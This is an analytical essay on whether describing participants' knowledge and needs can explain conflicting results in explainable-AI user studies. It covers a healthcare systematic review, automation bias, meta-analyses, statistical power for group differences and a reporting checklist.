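If studies described participants' knowledge and needs in the same terms, readers might see why one team finds that an explanation improves people's decisions and another finds no effect. Analysts could also pool results from participants with similar knowledge and needs and estimate an effect for each combination.

*A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) cites the survey by Rong and colleagues for the finding that user studies often disagree about trust, usability, understanding and performance. The framework by Suresh and colleagues might help explain these conflicts, but they call its use for comparing studies speculative and support it with examples rather than a user study. We can test this use by checking whether different teams apply the framework's terms in the same way, and whether results differ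 more between its categories than within them.

### The grid in 82 healthcare studies

Donoso-Guzmán, Sirka Kacafírková and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare*, used the grid to describe the participants in 82 user studies, probably its largest reuse so far. They searched five databases in May 2024, kept only studies with a working AI model, and excluded 18 papers whose participants had no knowledge relevant to the task. Three researchers coded the papers and discussed them until they agreed.

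| Knowledge that participants had | Studies |
|---|---|
| Data domain, formal | 75 |
| Data domain, instrumental | 56 |
| Data domain, personal | 8 |
| Machine learning, formal | 6 |
| Machine learning, instrumental | 9 |

The studies had 116 groups of participants. Only nine groups had recorded knowledge of both medicine and machine learning, and for most groups the papers didn't specify knowledge of machine learning at all. This literature therefore offers almost no evidence on whether doctors benefit more from explanations once they understand models. Evidence about patients is also scarce, since personal knowledge of the domain appears in only eight studies, and only three of those examined how people who had lived with a condition used the explanations. Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues also adopted the milieu as a category, but they give no figures for it when describing the participants.

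The review was meant to advise researchers on what to measure, not to reconcile conflicting results. It is still a useful test of whether a second team would use the terms as the first did, and the second team did not.

| Term | Suresh and colleagues | Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Instrumental | Ability to apply theory with tools, learned through practice | Applied expertise from practical experience, such as a doctor's specialism |
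| Personal | Memories, intuitions and values that are hard to write down | Lived experience, which in medicine mainly means being a patient; for machine learning, it includes what a doctor has taught herself out of interest |

Two of the studies compared residents with specialists. Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues credited both groups with formal knowledge of medicine, but only the specialists with instrumental knowledge. Under the original definition, a resident who examines patients every day has instrumental knowledge too. The new definition has the advantage of capturing how much experience people have, which the original grid leaves out. But a reader who combines the review with a study that follows the original definition will put similar residents in different cells.

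The meaning of "personal" changed even more. A doctor who teaches herself to use a machine learning toolkit at home has instrumental knowledge in the original sense, which depends on what she can do. The review would count this as personal knowledge because nobody taught her. A specialist's memories of earlier patients were a standard example of personal knowledge, but they have no obvious place in the review if the category is mainly for patients.

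The way missing information was coded could also distort comparisons. If a paper mentioned "medical experts" without describing their experience, Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues recorded only formal knowledge. In the earlier invented example, an explanation raises residents' accuracy by 8 points and specialists' by 1. If a quarter of the people in the "formal only" category are really specialists, the category's average gain is 0.75 × 8 + 0.25 × 1 = 6.25 points, and the apparent gap between the categories shrinks from 7 points to 5.25. A separate code for "not reported" would prevent this.

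The team classified needs by the six usage contexts of Liao and colleagues instead of the seven objectives. Fifty studies dealt with decision support, 24 with assessing a system's capabilities, nine with learning about a domain, three with improving a model and one with auditing. None dealt with adapting a system to one's own purposes. Contesting a decision isn't one of the six contexts, so the review can't show whether anyone has studied it in healthcare.

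### Explaining contradictions by who, why and what

Ziadeh and Knoche tried to explain contradictory results in their *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*. They categorise studies by who analyses the data, why they do it and what the data are. "Who" covers knowledge of the domain, of analysis and of AI. "Why" separates diagnostic tasks, such as deciding whether a patient has cancer, from prognostic tasks, such as predicting whether the patient will recover. In a third type, inferential tasks, people explain a past event, such as a fall in a hospital's quality of care, without all the relevant data. "What" includes the type of data, the number of variables and how clear-cut each case is. They applied the scheme to 37 studies, although they also give the number as 41.

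Their most successful example is automation bias, the tendency to accept an AI's recommendation even when it is wrong. Some studies found it and others didn't. The table arranges those studies by the differences that Ziadeh and Knoche describe.

| Participants and task | Found automation bias | Found none |
|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers with no stake in the task | 5 | 0 |
| Domain experts with a task unlike their own work | 2 | 0 |
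| Domain experts with a task from their own work | 3, with weaker evidence | 4 |

The first column adds up to ten, although Ziadeh and Knoche say that nine studies found automation bias. Their list counts one study twice and omits two that they discuss later.

The pattern is unlikely to be due to chance alone, because if the rows had nothing to do with the results, all four studies without automation bias would fall in the last row only about 3.5% of the time. But Ziadeh and Knoche looked for an explanation after they knew the results, and anyone who tries enough categories will find one that fits.

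They suggest that participants who gain nothing from a good decision have little reason to check the AI's advice. This explanation is plausible, and it concerns motivation more than knowledge. The experts in the middle row had relevant training and still showed automation bias. However, there are only two such studies, and no study tested lay people with a personal stake, such as patients considering their own treatment. Ziadeh and Knoche add that four of the studies with automation bias used prognostic tasks, which are harder. All four tested crowd workers, so task difficulty and the lack of a stake are both possible explanations for the first row.

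Their second example is less convincing. Some studies found that global explanations helped people understand a model, while others found that they only added work. Ziadeh and Knoche propose that global explanations help with predictions from tables of data, where people can't easily see how the inputs lead to the output. With text, people can read the source and judge for themselves. They cite two studies on each side. According to their table, one of the two unfavourable studies used numerical and categorical data, not text. The other used text, but its task was diagnostic, whereas they describe the unfavourable studies as prognostic. They also cite one of the favourable studies elsewhere as evidence that global explanations had no effect. The proposal may still be right, but these four studies fit it too poorly to support it.

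A third example concerns AI systems that analyse data through conversation. In four studies, people with domain or analysis expertise wanted the system to report which methods it had used, while lay people in two studies didn't ask for this. Knowledge seems to matter here because the name of a statistical test means little to someone who has never studied statistics.

Ziadeh and Knoche could not test most of their other categories because only one study reported how many variables participants had to consider, and only one reported how clear-cut the cases were. Adopting a better vocabulary would not fill in details that the original researchers left out.

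### Nimmo and colleagues' mostly negative result

Nimmo and colleagues' *User Characteristics in Explainable AI* provides the best evidence that detailed profiles may not be worth collecting. In the study, 149 people aged 18 to 67, recruited online, acted as moderators for an imaginary social media platform. An AI model had labelled 100 comments as toxic or non-toxic. For each comment, LIME highlighted the ten words that had influenced the label most and showed their weights. Participants had 20 minutes to check as many comments as they could, and were allowed to correct the labels or the weights.

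Before the task, participants filled in a ten-item personality questionnaire and rated their experience with AI, machine learning and explanations. Afterwards they rated their trust and understanding, and took a 12-question test of their actual understanding, worth up to 15 points. Nimmo and colleagues then estimated how each characteristic related to each outcome. The table shows the main results for actual understanding.

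| Characteristic | Associated difference in score | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Ten more years of age | −0.65 | below 0.001 |
| Male rather than female | +0.12 | 0.80 |
| One more point of AI experience, from 0 to 10 | −0.13 | 0.57 |
| One more point of openness to new ideas, from 1 to 7 | −0.47 | 0.03 |

Age and the personality trait of openness were the only characteristics related to actual understanding, and age and personality together explained only 11% of the differences in score. No characteristic predicted how actively people used the system. More open participants trusted it less, but the overall analysis of trust was not significant. When Nimmo and colleagues put all eight characteristics into one analysis, age also predicted how well people thought they understood, though that analysis explained only about 5% of the differences.

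Nimmo and colleagues conclude that lay users may be more alike than different, and they question whether explanations should be tailored to fine details of the user. Even the result for openness is doubtful. Eight characteristics and four outcomes give 32 possible relationships, so one or two p-values would be expected to fall below 0.05 by chance. Nimmo and colleagues also suspect a measurement error, because the short questionnaire is known to measure openness poorly. The result for age is much less likely to be due to chance.

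A defender of the grid can reply that the study compared only people at the lower end of one part of it. Participants' experience with AI ranged from 1 to 6, and 95% of them were between 1 and 4. Nimmo and colleagues chose comments because judging them takes no specialist knowledge, so knowledge of the data domain hardly mattered. They didn't recruit professional moderators or data scientists, and they didn't ask whether participants had been targets of online abuse, which would count as personal knowledge of the milieu.

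The reply is fair, but it shows only that the other cells might matter, which doesn't support the grid. The result for AI experience is also less conclusive than it looks. The published standard error gives a 95% interval of about 1.7 points lower to 1.0 points higher on the test for a three-point difference in experience. The study makes a large benefit of experience unlikely within that narrow range, but it doesn't show that experience is irrelevant.

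A more basic problem with using the study against the grid is that every participant saw explanations, so the results show who understood the system but not who gained from having it explained. Older participants might have scored just as far below younger ones without explanations. To test whether age moderates the effect of explanations, the study would have needed a group that saw none.

Truss and colleagues compared ratings with and without the text that a language model had added to charts. People who used AI more often in everyday life gained more trust from the text (p = 0.002), a result that remained significant after correction for the number of tests. But people who often used explanation tools gained less perceived understanding. On the grid, everyday AI use is instrumental knowledge of the milieu, while the use of explanation tools is instrumental knowledge of machine learning.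 A single question about "AI experience" would have combined these two kinds of knowledge, which may have opposite effects. The analyses were exploratory and relied on ratings from 128 people, so they don't yet establish the pattern, but they justify asking about each kind of knowledge separately in the next study.

Nimmo and colleagues do agree with the supporters of shared terms that researchers won't be able to compare results until they standardise how they measure both users and outcomes. They also recommend studying groups that differ more, such as data scientists, domain experts and regulators. For a study of lay people doing an everyday task, recording participants' ages and giving them a short knowledge test is probably enough. The full grid is more likely to be useful when participants come from several of these groups.

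### Meta-analyses of explanations and expertise

A meta-analysis combines the results of many studies, so it could reveal effects of participants' knowledge that single studies miss. A limited search found no meta-analysis that codes what participants know and tests whether it changes the effect of explanations, although several recent ones come close to doing this.

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) pooled 33 studies from 27 articles. People who received an AI's prediction with an explanation did better than people without AI by 0.52 standard deviations. Their advantage over people who received the prediction alone was only 0.09 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from 0.01 to 0.16. If scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, as in the invented loan study, that smaller advantage is about 2 points. Without the studies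 at high risk of bias, it falls to 0.07 and the interval just includes zero.

Haag tested two possible moderators, the type of explanation and the risk of bias. The type of explanation (feature weights, counterfactuals or examples) made no significant difference. Participants' expertise was not one of the planned comparisons.

The meta-analysis shows how much pooling depends on the task. Haag included only decisions with a right and a wrong answer, and left out studies in which people guessed what the model would predict. Chance could not account for about half of the remaining variation between results. When Haag removed five unusual estimates, that share fell to 15%. Knowledge and needs might therefore explain little of the variation once the tasks are similar. But removing the most extreme results always makes the rest look more consistent, and those five may come from studies with unusual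 participants.

*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) covers far more results, with 1,955 from 420 papers about people working with generative AI. It found that crowd workers gained less from AI than other participants did (p < 0.001). This comparison is the closest to a large-scale test of expertise, but it groups participants by where they were recruited rather than by what they know.

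Sample size could also explain part of the difference. Vaccaro and colleagues found that smaller experiments reported larger gains, and studies that recruit online tend to be larger, as they were in the review by Kim and colleagues.

Vaccaro and colleagues also found larger gains in experiments where the AI gave an explanation. This seems to conflict with Haag's small effect, but they made different comparisons. Haag compared people with and without explanations within the same study. Vaccaro and colleagues compared experiments that had explanations with others that didn't, and the experiments may also have differed in their tasks, participants or AI systems. Haag's method is therefore better for estimating what the explanation adds, although Haag's results mostly reflect simpler decisions than those people now make with generative AI.

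Medicine has the most studies that compare levels of expertise directly. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* found 34 studies that examined clinicians' expertise, though they tested AI assistance in general and not only explanations. Nine found similar gains for experts and non-experts, six found larger gains for non-experts, and two found larger gains for experts. Each study defined "expert" in its own way, usually by years of experience or level of training, so a resident could count as an expert when compared with medical students but not when compared with specialists.

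The evidence on explanations alone is similarly mixed. In *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, explanations raised clinicians' trust in 24 of 33 assessments. Results were mixed in seven others, often depending on the type of explanation or the clinician's expertise. A dermatology study reported in HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* (2026) also found that benefits and risks varied with expertise.

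Job titles are too coarse to capture this variation. *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, 2025) found that trust, reliance and performance varied even among ten sonographers.

A meta-analysis comparing trust across levels of expertise would have few studies to draw on. *Is Trust Correlated With Explainability in AI?* (2025) selected 90 studies, of which only five presented explanations at several levels for users with different expertise. Researchers would also have to assume that trust scores mean the same thing for experts and lay people, which nobody seems to have checked.

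### Why group differences need such large samples

The nine medical studies that found similar gains for experts and non-experts may simply have been too small to detect a difference. Suppose N people are divided equally between an explanation and no explanation, and their scores have a standard deviation of s. The standard error, which measures the uncertainty of the estimated effect, is

√(s² ÷ (N/2) + s² ÷ (N/2)) = 2s ÷ √N

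Now suppose half of each group are experts. The researcher wants to know how much the effect for experts differs from the effect for novices. That calculation uses four averages, each based on only N/4 people:

√(4 × s² ÷ (N/4)) = 4s ÷ √N

The estimated difference in an explanation's effect between experts and novices is twice as uncertain as the estimated main effect. Uncertainty falls only with the square root of the sample size, so a study needs four times as many people to detect a difference as large as the main effect, and sixteen times as many to detect a difference half that size.

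The invented loan study had 336 participants and could detect a difference of 10 points between two explanations. It would need 1,344 participants, half of them with training in lending, to detect that one explanation's advantage is 10 points larger for people with that training than for people without it. If the advantage were only 5 points larger, it would need 5,376. If only one participant in ten had training, detecting the 10-point difference in advantage would require about 11 times the original sample instead of four times.

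*Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), a study of AI advice on investments, shows the problem in practice. Participants with less investment expertise felt more influenced by the AI and moved further towards its advice, but the study found no reliable evidence that the effect of a personalised style or context depended on expertise. Each version of the style or context had only 36 to 52 people with high expertise. With about 44 experts in each of two versions, the effect of personalisation would have to differ between experts and novices by about 0.6 standard deviations for a study to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, even with an unlimited number of novices. The direct effects of expertise that the study reports were smaller, mostly between 0.3 and 0.5. The lack of a reliable result is therefore weak evidence that personalisation works equally well for everyone.

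Covering the full framework requires far more data. Its nine cells of knowledge and seven objectives give 63 combinations, so even if the 116 groups in the healthcare review were spread evenly, there would be fewer than two for each. People also usually have several kinds of knowledge at once. If each cell is either present or absent, there are 2⁹ = 512 possible profiles, and 3,584 combinations of a profile with an objective. No field will ever cover them all, so researchers have to choose one or two cells that they expect to matter, name them before the study starts, and recruit enough people with and without that knowledge.

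### What coded studies can show

Meta-regression is the usual way to test a moderator across studies. The analyst codes each study, for example as 1 if it tested specialists and 0 if it tested residents, and fits an equation:

effect in a study = a + b × code + the study's own deviation + sampling error

Here a is the average effect for residents, and b is how much the effect differs for specialists. More precise studies get more weight. If explanations raise accuracy by about 8 points in the resident studies and 1 point in the specialist studies, b is about −7.

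The equation can't separate moderators that always occur together. In this invented example, the entries are average gains from an explanation.

| | Diagnostic task | Prognostic task |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 2 points (3 studies) | No studies |
| Online workers | No studies | 8 points (3 studies) |

The difference of 6 points could come from the participants, the task, or both. More studies of the same two combinations of participants and task wouldn't help show which, but a study of physicians with a prognostic task would. If it found a gain of 7 points, the task would seem to account for 5 of the 6 points and the participants for 1, though that conclusion would rest on a single study. The evidence on automation bias has a similar gap, because the prognostic tasks that Ziadeh and Knoche mention all come from studies with crowd workers.

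Some categories also have too few results to compare. Vaccaro and colleagues dropped any category with fewer than three results or fewer than two experiments because they couldn't estimate its uncertainty. That rule would exclude the healthcare review's only study of auditing. They also left out results they couldn't categorize. Doing the same for knowledge of machine learning in the healthcare studies would remove most of the groups, and the few that remained might be unusual. Vaccaro and colleagues tested each moderator separately without correcting for the number of tests, so they treat the differences as descriptive and not as proof of a cause.

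Some of these problems go away if each study gives specialists and residents the same task, AI and explanation, then reports the specialists' gain minus the residents' gain. A meta-analysis can pool these differences without comparing one team's physicians with another team's online workers. Thirty of the 82 healthcare studies had more than one group, so some of the data may already exist if those studies reported each group's results separately. Even pooled differences don't prove that knowledge is the cause, because specialists are also older than residents and have more authority.

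### What every study should report

Most studies cannot be pooled because they are poorly reported or their designs are unsuitable. Haag found 235 reports of experiments that tested a relevant type of explanation and measured people's performance, but could use only 27. Another 82 had no suitable control group. For eight more, neither the paper nor its authors supplied a standard deviation.

AI is making the rest of the work much easier. In *AutoAnalysis*, AI agents searched the literature, selected papers and extracted the results. A second agent, built on another company's model, checked the figures from 30 papers and found no errors in the means, standard deviations or sample sizes. Similar agents could probably code hundreds of papers for the nine kinds of knowledge, but only where the papers include the necessary information. Vaccaro and colleagues want larger audits of how well agents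 code moderators.

Ziadeh and Knoche recommend reporting participants' domain, analysis and AI expertise with objective indicators, along with details of the data and the task. The table combines their advice with the information needed for a meta-analysis. The examples come from the invented loan study, and their results are also invented.

| What to report | Example | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
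| Each kind of knowledge the task draws on, with the question or test used | "Have you had training in lending?" 32 yes, 304 no, 0 not recorded | Others can recode the answers, and "none" stays separate from "not reported" |
| Definitions of the categories | Instrumental knowledge as Suresh and colleagues define it | The same word can mean different things in two papers |
| Intended stakeholders, actual participants and their stake | For refused applicants; tested on people refused in the past two years, who judged other people's cases | Motivation may affect how carefully people check the AI |
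| Objective and task | Contest a decision; detect mistaken behaviour | Results from different tasks may not belong together |
| Cases and the AI's accuracy | 12 refusals, of which six should be reversed; number of entries in each file | Difficulty and error rates can change the result |
| Explanations and comparison groups | Full text of the weights, counterfactuals and placebo; one group with no explanation | A gain over no explanation differs from a gain over a placebo |
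| Number of people, mean and standard deviation for each condition and knowledge group | Counterfactual, no lending training: 76 people, mean 68%, SD 20 | Analysts can calculate the effect for each group |
| Difference between the groups' effects, even if it is not significant | The counterfactual's advantage over the placebo was 3 points smaller with lending training (95% interval: 24 smaller to 18 larger) | One study's estimate may be too uncertain to use alone, but others can pool it |
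| Which comparisons were planned | Lending training planned; computing background exploratory | Readers can allow for chance findings |
| Anonymous data for each participant, if consent and privacy allow | Knowledge answers and all 12 decisions | Others can test moderators that the authors didn't consider |
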